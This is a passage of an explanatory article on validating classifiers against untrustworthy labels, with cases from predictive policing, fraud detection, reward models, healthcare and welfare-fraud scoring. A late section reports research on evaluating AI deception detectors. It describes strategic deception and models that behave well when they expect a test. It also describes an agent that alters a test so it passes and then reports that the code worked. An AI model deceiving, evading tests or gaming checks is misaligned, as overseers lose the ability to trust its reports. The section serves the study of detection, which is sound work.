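# Validating classifiers when no label can be trusted as the truth

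## How a classifier can score well against the wrong labels

A classifier sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as fraudulent and genuine payments, or scans with and without a tumour. Most classifiers first give each case a score that rises with the estimated chance that the case is positive, meaning that it belongs to the category the operator is looking for. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but also raises more false alarms.

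To check a classifier, an evaluator runs it on cases with known answers and counts how often its output matches them. For some tasks these answers can be treated as the truth, since few people would dispute whether a photograph shows a cat. But classifiers also help decide where police patrol, which card payments go through and which of two chatbot answers counts as better. In those settings the "known answer" is what somebody recorded, and it may be wrong.

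The target concept is what the classifier should detect, such as crime. The reference label is the recorded label that the evaluator treats as the truth. A proxy label is a recorded event that stands in for the target concept, as an arrest stands in for a crime. A classifier can match its reference labels perfectly and still be badly wrong about the target concept.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

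Every decision by a two-way classifier falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, which some fields call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN).
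- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged, TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false positive rate.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, (TP + FN) / all cases.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 80 of those along with 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Its recall is 80% and its specificity is 98%, but its precision is only 29% (80 of 278), so most of the payments it flags are genuine. If the prevalence of fraud were 10% instead of 1%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 82%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide at low prevalence because this classifier scores 97.8% while a rule that never flags anything scores 99%.

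All of these definitions contain the word "truly", but an evaluator has only reference labels to fill in the cells. A published precision figure is therefore the share of flagged cases whose *reference label* is positive. How far that differs from precision on the target concept depends on how the labels were produced.

### Police forecasts, fraud scores and reward models

The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank overview from July 2026, defines predictive policing as the use of data analysis to identify likely places, times or people for police intervention. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, describes an early place-based system. It used calls for service and the type, time and place of past incidents to map 500-by-500-foot squares where a particular crime seemed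 more likely than usual. Police patrolled those squares or parked a car there. Many of the first programmes have since ended or changed, though Ferguson notes that predictive analytics are now a common part of everyday police systems. West Midlands Police in England, for example, has forecast knife crime by under-25s since April 2024. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024) explains that the forecasts use data from the force's own crime system, and that a dedicated team considers them alongside intelligence reports when it plans patrols.

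The best-known early product, PredPol, borrowed its mathematics from earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in region $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the region's background rate. Each earlier incident, at time $t_i$, raises the estimate; $\theta$ controls the size of the increase and $\omega$ controls how fast it fades. The sum includes only logged incidents, which residents reported or officers discovered on patrol. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be logged, which can differ from where crime will happen.

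Fraud detection works on individual transactions. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe how this works from inside the travel company Booking.com. A model scores each purchase or new account. A decision system combines the score with rules written by human investigators, then approves the request, asks for more verification, passes the case to an investigator or blocks it. Insurers and benefit agencies can treat claims similarly. The threshold for blocking a request should depend on the costs of each kind of error. If a missed fraud costs 100 and blocking a genuine sale loses 5 of profit, blocking is cheaper once the probability of fraud exceeds 5/105, just under 5%. This calculation requires scores that can be read as probabilities, and calibrating them requires good enough labels. The labels come from investigators, who take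 minutes to days per case, and from outside notices, such as those from card issuers, which can take weeks.

Reward models belong to the training of chatbots. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, then adjust the language model (the "policy") so that its answers earn high scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a widely used style of test for such models, give the usual formula, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

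$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that a person picks the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over the pairs. This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

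This is effectively an ordinary classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on score differences. Each case is a pair of answers, its score is the difference between their scores, and the threshold is zero. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would change no prediction, so a raw score of 7, for example, does not measure an amount of quality.

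### What goes wrong with the labels

People sometimes dispute the label, most obviously for reward models, where the label is somebody's opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to choose again between the same pairs of answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With such a small sample, the 68% could easily be ten points off. Still, a reward model that reproduced every first-day choice would have scored only 68% against the same people's later choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that some annotations express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference at all, and that developers lack tools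 for telling which is which. Even a stable preference can produce a bad label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an annotator may favour the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or the more confident one when it is wrong.

Rare positives cause a different problem by limiting precision. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018, leaving out the 129 locations that officers had visited in case their presence had deterred a crime. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported, a precision below 0.5%. Some of the misses were unavoidable because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day. Most forecasts had to miss however well the software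 ranked the locations. Counting unreported crimes would still leave precision low. Victims in the United States reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, but even if only a quarter of the relevant crimes in Plainfield had reached the police, and the unreported ones followed the same pattern, precision would stay under 2%.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when the class is rare. In the example of 10,000 payments, if investigators wrongly marked 1% of the genuine ones as fraud, they would create 99 false labels, about as many as there are real frauds.

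A system can also help to produce its own labels. Police officers discover offences where the forecast sent them. Because a blocked payment never goes through, the company is left with a suspicion and no evidence either way, as Tax and colleagues stress. Statisticians speak of selective labels when labels exist only for cases on which a particular decision was taken, and of a feedback loop when a system's output changes the data that later train or test it. The strength of the effect depends on which data the system uses. For instance, Ferguson's early tool excluded arrests, which removed one way for patrols to influence its data.

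Reward models have a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improves the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the company samples conversations with the deployed model, has annotators compare answers, and trains the next reward models on these comparisons. The deployed model therefore shapes the conversations from which its successor's labels come. Increasingly, language models also compare the answers in place of humans. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that such models agree with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for humans. This agreement is evidence that the labels are right only if the models do not share the same mistakes.

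| Fault | Police forecasts | Fraud scores | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dispute the label | Was it an offence, and of what type? | Did the customer authorise the payment? | Which of two acceptable answers is better? |
| Positives are rare | Few squares see a given crime in a given shift | Few payments are fraudulent | Few of the compared answers contain a severe flaw |
| The system produced the label | Officers log what they find on forecast-led patrols | Blocking hides what the payment was | Earlier models shape the conversations, and models may pick the winner |

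The rarity row applies least well to the reward-model column. Every pair has a winner by construction, so guessing scores 50%. Test designers can change that figure. Most of RewardBench 2, for example, sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. Rarity matters again when the goal is to detect an occasional serious fault, such as dangerous advice in an otherwise pleasant reply.

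### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 offences in a year, but police record 60 in A and 20 in B, perhaps because residents of B trust the police less or fewer officers pass through. A model trained on the records that reproduces them exactly will show three times as much crime in A as in B, even though both districts had the same number of offences.

The arithmetic behind the error is short. The ratio of recorded offences equals the ratio of actual offences multiplied by the ratio of recording rates:

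$$\frac{60}{20} = \frac{100}{100} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2}$$

The model fits the left-hand side. Infinitely many combinations on the right would give the same 3, including one in which police record 60% of offences everywhere and B really has only 33. Nobody can tell from the records alone which combination is correct. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about real data, more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City. Before an event appears in those records, a victim or witness may have to report it or an authority may have to detect it, and an official then has to register and classify it. Any of those steps can vary between neighbourhoods. The researchers use their method to pick out areas with unusual reporting patterns as candidates for investigation,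 but they do not treat these patterns as proof of underreporting.

If the model is used as a classifier and flags exactly the places and times of the 80 offences that police recorded, its precision and recall against the records are both 100%. Against the offences that took place, precision is still 100%, but recall is 60% in A, 20% in B and 40% overall. If the police then divide patrols in proportion to the forecasts, A gets 75% of them, although it has only 50% of the crime.

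A model that correctly estimated 100 offences in each district would differ from the recorded counts by 40 and 80, so an evaluator working from the records would reject it in favour of the model that is wrong about B.

### Why held-out data does not help

Developers usually guard against inflated scores by setting aside some labelled cases, training the model on the rest, and testing it only on the cases they set aside. This works well against overfitting, where a model has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. But the developer splits the data after the police have recorded it. Both parts went through the same recording process, with rates of 60% in A and 20% in B, so a model that fits one part will fit the other. Testing on next year's records has the same problem if the recording rates stay the same. West Midlands Police reports that its knife-crime model is 38% more accurate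 than a traditional hot-spot approach. If that accuracy was measured against the same crime system that supplies the model's inputs, the figure applies only to recorded knife crime.

Simulations can have the same fault. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared systems on data from Baltimore, assuming that the police database contained every crime and applying one fixed reporting probability to all neighbourhoods. The paper lists both simplifications as limitations. A uniform rate reduces every district's expected count by the same proportion and leaves the ratios between districts unchanged, so a simulation of this kind cannot produce or measure the distortion in the two-district example.

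When an evaluator cannot observe the ideal outcome, picks one reasonable proxy and computes the error against it, the verdict can depend on which proxy they picked. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls this practice brittle. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) retell a case from American healthcare in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. An algorithm for enrolling patients in a care programme looked equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when evaluators used healthcare costs as the label. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers switched to more direct measures of health need, they found substantial racial disparities in the same algorithm's predictions. Testing more patients with cost labels would only have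 increased confidence in the first, mistaken result.

Meta had a similar problem with version 12 of its chat model. Nie and colleagues kept the conversations for offline evaluation separate from those for training. On the held-out user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. In a seven-day randomised test on real users, however, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth barely changed. Using separate conversations had not prevented the misleading score, because the reward model used for scoring was built on the same kind of data as the one that had guided training. The one warning before release was that the win rate dropped to 43.7% on conversations from internal testers, a different population.

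## State the target and trace how each label was made

An evaluator should first define the target in a sentence that a stranger could apply, before looking at what the database holds. "Crime" is too vague, but "somebody broke into a building in this square between 4 p.m. and midnight" works better because two people who knew all the facts would nearly always agree on whether it happened. The evaluator should then list every event and person between that fact and the label in the file.

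### From the event to the record

Suppose the label is an arrest for burglary. The occupant has to notice the break-in and decide to call the police. An officer has to agree that it was a burglary and file a report. Detectives have to find a suspect, and an officer has to decide that there are grounds for an arrest. A clerk then enters an offence code, a time and an address. A real burglary can go unlabelled if any of these steps fails. The process can also produce false labels, since police may arrest the wrong person or the clerk may pick the wrong code.

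The chance that a burglary leads to an arrest is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the case has passed the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{arrest} \mid \text{burglary}) = p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{reported}} \times p_{\text{recorded}} \times p_{\text{arrested}}$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, about 8% of burglaries lead to an arrest, while about 40% lead to a police report. For a forecast of where burglaries happen, the report is probably the better label because fewer decisions separate it from the break-in. Arrests in another district would halve if residents there called the police half as often, or if detectives there solved half as many cases. The evaluator couldn't tell these causes apart from the arrest count alone, but with the steps listed, they can check a victim survey for low reporting and the force's own unsolved cases for a low arrest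 rate.

For card fraud, the target might be "somebody paid with this card without the holder's permission". A label can come from a dispute, which requires the company to let the payment through, the cardholder to spot it on a statement and dispute it, and the bank to accept the dispute and notify the company. It can also come from one of the company's investigators, who reviews the payment and judges whether it was fraud. Cardholders overlook small sums, and some dispute payments that they or a relative made. An investigator may have little to go on beyond the details the model has already used. "Confirmed fraud" can therefore mean that a bank accepted a customer's claim or that an employee found the payment suspicious, and the file should record which.

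The target is hardest to state when the label is a preferred answer. "Better" could mean more accurate, more useful to the person who asked, safer or more pleasant to read, and the developer chooses among these, knowingly or not, when writing the annotators' instructions. Somebody also selects the prompts, and one or more models generate the answers. An annotator reads two answers, perhaps without the time or knowledge to check the facts, and picks one. If the interface doesn't allow ties, a near coin-flip looks the same in the data as a firm preference. The developer may then drop or merge votes where annotators disagreed.

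A classifier's score can depend more on who issued the labels than on anything about the model. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, tested models that assign subject categories to scientific documents, using micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The models scored about 0.54 against labels from routine indexing but only about 0.03 against independently verified labels, with the largest drops in the finest categories. Ranking measures fell less, so the models had evidently learned something about which categories fit. Still, anyone relying on the first score alone would have put nearly useless category assignments into service.

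### Construct validity

Psychologists had the same difficulty with tests of anxiety or intelligence, where nobody can look up the right answer. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a researcher should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) group the predictive and concurrent kinds together. In both, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of an outcome (the "criterion") and computes the correlation between the two. Scoring a classifier against reference labels is the same kind of study, with the labels as the criterion.

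Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Researchers assess it when no available criterion fully defines that concept. They write down how the concept should relate to other things if the theory is right, then check whether the scores behave that way. For example, a test of anxiety should give higher scores shortly before surgery than a month after it. Successful predictions about very different outcomes are stronger evidence than several about similar ones. Psychologists have often skipped this work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them have quantified these relations, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

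In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the idea to algorithms. They argue that a system that scores "risk of reoffending" or "teacher effectiveness" contains a measurement model, a set of assumptions that connect something unobservable to recorded data. Computer scientists tend to test how well a system predicts the recorded data, but not whether those assumptions hold. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, all matters of degree, four of which translate readily into tests of a label.

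A label has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. To test this, an evaluator can list the kinds of case that belong to the concept and the kinds that do not, then mark which of them could receive a positive label. The documentation for COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This label fails in both directions because it leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

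A label has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept. An evaluator could rank districts by recorded burglaries and again by a survey of victims, then correlate the two rankings. The evaluator also needs some independent reason to trust the other measure. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests, simply because all of them substitute arrests for crime.

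A label has discriminant validity if it does not follow something it should not. For preferred answers, one test is to predict the winner from length and formatting alone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on five public sets of labels. Predictors given only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Good answers may also tend to look different, so this does not prove that people voted on looks. But a judge model could agree with two-thirds of those votes without understanding an answer. Attempts to remove length as a clue can also backfire. RewardBench's designers made sure that the chosen answer was never longer than the rejected one, and as a result the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs.

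Predictive validity is the extent to which a measurement forecasts something that is related to the concept but was not used to build the measurement. A test on held-out cases therefore does not establish it. A payment company could check whether cards with a fraud label later appear in other merchants' fraud reports more often than similar cards without that label. For a reward model, the equivalent test is to train a policy on the model's scores and examine how the policy behaves.

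The other three aspects are whether the results look plausible (face validity), whether they support known hypotheses, and what happens when people use the results. Plausibility is the weakest. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) recommends using it only to reject implausible measures, which are probably wrong, because a plausible measure may be wrong too.

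Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that fits judge models particularly well. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits left the meaning alone, such as a change of formatting, and others altered it, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. For a judge $J$, a claim $x$ and an edited version $Tx$, the two measures are

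$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits that change the meaning.}$$

Seven judge models had an $S$ of 0.945 and an $R$ of 0.319 when thresholds were set so that verdicts were at least 90% stable under harmless edits. They kept their verdict after almost every harmless edit, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it. A judge that returned the same verdict for everything would score 1 on $S$ and 0 on $R$, so consistency alone is no evidence that a judge measures the right thing. The experiment covers one narrow criterion, and judges may respond better on others.

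### Health cost in place of health need

The care-programme algorithm from the previous section, which used health costs as its label, is probably the best-documented case of a failed proxy. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's scores, the data behind them, and the patients' later costs and health, which outsiders seldom get. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

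The label was two substitutions away from the target. The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developer assumed that the greatest needs would produce the greatest costs. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second assumption. If $R$ is the risk score and $Y$ an outcome, an unbiased score should satisfy

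$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The algorithm came close to this when $Y$ was cost, but not when $Y$ was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

The averages for the whole sample help explain this. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits. Among Black and white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the cost gap was about $1,800 a year, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A model that predicted cost perfectly would have reproduced this gap in its scores.

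Checking representation alone would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 18% of the programme, so they appeared to be getting more than their share. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that gave the places of healthier white patients just above the cut-off to sicker Black patients just below it, until both groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the developer on a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness along with cost, which reduced the disparity by more than 80%.

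The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may have uncounted illnesses. That would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Laboratory results and blood pressure depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, and by those measures too, Black patients were sicker at the same score. This is a convergent check of the kind Jacobs and Wallach describe. The study did not test whether the sickest patients would benefit most.

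### What Rotterdam counted as welfare fraud

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, along with training data that the city had disclosed by accident. The model turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1, and on average the city selected about 1,000 of the highest scorers for investigation each year.

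Each person in the training data was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes" covered unintentional breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes a positive more neutrally, as a benefit that did not match the recipient's actual situation. One of the city's income consultants made that finding after an investigation. A city council motion, *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), gives examples of small, honest mistakes that counted, including unintentionally failing to report a paid job and filling in a form wrongly.

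Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch when every other input stayed the same. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on Dutch forms, the model could have predicted its label correctly in these cases without giving the city any information about dishonesty. Lighthouse Reports could not check this because it never received the labels.

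The prevalence figures have the same ambiguity. About half the people in the training data had a positive label, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The rest of the training data came from anonymous tips, themed investigations of particular groups and the model's own selections. The 21% is a rate of incorrect payments, and the share that involved deceit is unknown. Estimates of welfare fraud elsewhere measure money rather than people. Lighthouse Reports (2023) notes that some national auditors put fraud at 0.2–0.4% of benefit spending, while consulting firms that often sell the detection systems put it at nearly 5%. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found an incorrect payment, about 32 in 100 flagged people had one, with or without deceit.

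Official descriptions of a system also need checking. According to the register entry, the algorithm did not process age. Lighthouse Reports found age among the inputs, and the city's internal evaluation ranked it as the most important one. The English entry is an automatic translation, and the city changed the algorithm's inputs several times, so the two accounts may refer to different versions. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

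Amsterdam built a similar model more carefully, but its label was even further from fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the training cases had this label, although staff normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A model trained on such labels learns which applications made past caseworkers suspicious. Amsterdam shelved its model in November 2023 after a pilot in which it barely improved on the caseworkers' hit rate.

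### How good the labels are in lie-detection research

Researchers who train software to detect lies in text often have no records to check the statements against, such as the bank statements a welfare investigator can request. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of this work and pooled the results of 3,653 models. The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 36 of the reports, or 12.46%, used labels that were both clear and verifiable.

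The review mentions six levels of label quality and defines four. The accuracies below are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for other features of the studies, such as data type and the proportion of lies to true statements.

| Label quality | How researchers decided what was a lie | Estimated accuracy | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | They could check the statement, such as a description of an object or a video | 82.2% | reference level |
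| Clear but not verifiable | They told participants to lie or be truthful and relied on them to comply | 87.9% | +5.7 |
| Directly inferred | They used a plausible proxy, such as a judge's decision in a trial | 77.0% | −5.2 |
| Indirectly inferred | They used an unreliable proxy, such as other people's impressions | 12.8% | −69.4 |

The most common kind of label, used in 110 reports, was clear but not verifiable, and it went with the highest accuracy. This does not make it the best kind, because Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructions to lie or tell the truth may separate the two groups of texts more cleanly than real life does. Participants also mix truth and lies, for instance by building a false story from true memories, and the label ignores this. All these shifts compare different studies with different texts, so they show an association but do not isolate the effect of relabelling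 the same statements.

The figure for the lowest level does not reliably measure the effect of bad labels. Nearly all of those labels come from text that researchers found online, and Loconte and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the data source. The figure is also implausible, because a two-way classifier that was right only 12.8% of the time would be right 87.2% of the time if someone reversed its output.

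The field's most reused datasets, which appear in 74 of the reports, have a more specific fault in how their labels were made. Their genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. The label "fake" therefore coincides with a different website and group of writers, and a classifier can score well by recognising the site or the writers. Independent evidence that the reviews differ in honesty would not remove these differences. Researchers would need true and false reviews from the same people and the same site.

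### When nobody has agreed examples

Some concepts lack even a small set of cases that everyone accepts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that strategic deception is one of them. An AI system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Developers want a detector for this, possibly one that reads a model's internal activity, because a model that deceives strategically might also behave well whenever it expects a test. Validating the detector requires transcripts that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper gives three reasons why existing transcripts do not qualify.

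Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its answers mislead her, but the model may be producing a trained response to her name without aiming to influence what she believes. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, if the listener already knows the truth, a strategic deceiver should change its approach, while a reflex should stay the same.

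Role-play also makes it unclear what should be labeled dishonest. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a lying character deceives nobody. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model notice that the scene was artificial.

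Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and label a contradiction in another as a lie, but the prompt in the second conversation may also have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. By contrast, when Gemini played the MASK characters, it nearly always returned to its Gemini identity after a message that the role-play was over. The claim to be Qwen contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere, but it may have been sincere in the only sense Smith and colleagues use, which is that treating the model as believing it predicts what the model does.

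All three problems come from having to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. An observer who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation there are no actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues consider five ways to work around this problem.

| Workaround | Why it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
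|---|---|---|
| Label any statement that the model believes to be false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish the belief and decide whether fiction counts |
| Use the reasoning that a model writes before it answers | A written plan to deceive gives a clear label | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest", so a detector may learn to spot only the plans |
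| Train a chosen belief, or a habit of lying, into a model | Researchers know what they tried to put in | The belief may not have taken hold, and the lying may be a reflex |
| Study models in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Each case has many possible explanations, and the models may not deceive strategically at all |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | This has worked in other areas of machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without trusted strategic examples |

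A false report does damage whether or not the model intended to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that such behaviour is worth preventing, but think developers can usually find and correct it with ordinary behavioural tests. A detector of intent is meant for models that might evade those tests. They argue that a detector might already work on strategic deception, but that nobody can show this without trusted examples. Until those exist, a developer can choose a narrower target that leaves traces, such as "the agent altered a test so that it would pass, then reported that the code worked". Validation on that target supports only claims about altered tests, and the detector's name and documentation should not claim more.

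### A label record

In *gekleurde technologie*, Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that nobody could retrace the city's choices on ethical questions about its fraud algorithm. A written record for each source of labels avoids this, provided someone fills it in before seeing the classifier's scores. If two sources feed the same label column, such as bank notices and investigators' opinions, each needs its own record. The right-hand column below uses Rotterdam as an example, which the reader can replace with another system. An "unknown" entry is useful because it marks something to find out.

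| Field | What to write | Example: Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | One sentence that a stranger could apply | A recipient deliberately misled the city to obtain a benefit (if the target is fraud) |
| Positive label | The exact event on record | The benefit did not match the recipient's actual situation |
| Issuer | Who or what decided, and from what evidence | An income consultant, after an investigation |
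| Steps | Every event and decision from the target to the label | Change in circumstances, no correct report of it, selection, investigation, finding |
| Entry | How cases came up for labelling | Random sample, anonymous tips, themed investigations, the model's score |
| Missing cases | Who could not receive a label | Everyone whom the city did not investigate |
| False positives | What gets a positive label without fitting the target | Honest mistakes |
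| False negatives | What fits the target without getting a positive label | Deceit that the consultant did not uncover |
| Influence of the system | Whether it chose the case, and whether the issuer saw its score | It chose some cases; unknown whether consultants saw scores |
| Period and version | Dates, and any change in the rules or inputs | 2017 to 2021, with a new model each year |
| Independent check | A measure that avoids at least one of the steps above | The random sample avoids targeted selection but relies on the same kind of finding |

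## Measure disagreement before measuring accuracy

If several people could have issued a label, the evaluator can ask at least two of them to label the same sample of cases independently. Their rate of disagreement limits what any later accuracy figure can mean, and the evaluator should decide how to handle the disagreements based on what caused them.

### Why raters split

Suppose three people judge whether a comment is toxic, and two say yes. The third may have misread the comment, interpreted the question in a different but reasonable way, or understood both and disagreed about what counts as toxic.

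*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a question ambiguous if it lacks the information needed to settle on one reading, and vague if it doesn't indicate where to draw the line. In its example of ambiguity, raters have to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. The two would probably agree if they were told who said it and where.

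| Cause of the split | How to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same person often changes the answer when asked again | Attention checks, more raters |
| Ambiguous or vague question | Answers converge after the evaluator adds context or sharpens the definition | Rewrite the question |
| Difference of view | People repeat their own answers even when the question is clear | Record whose view each label expresses |

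Real data usually mix all three. Removing a few bad raters seldom separates the three, because carelessness is a matter of degree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* used the PluriHarms dataset to compare how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would have varied at random. Most people's ratings varied less than they would have at random, but the ratios of actual to random variation formed a continuous spread, with no gap between good and bad raters.

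A majority vote turns all three kinds of split into the same label, "toxic". It can also remove a real view almost entirely. Suppose a fifth of people find a remark insulting. Three randomly chosen raters will produce a majority for "insulting" about 10% of the time, and five raters only about 6%. Adding raters is the usual remedy for carelessness, but here it makes the minority's view even rarer in the labels. Statistical models that estimate each rater's error rate can weight the votes better, but they usually assume one true answer per item and so count the dissent as error.

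### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. It can look high simply because one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that the raters would reach if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

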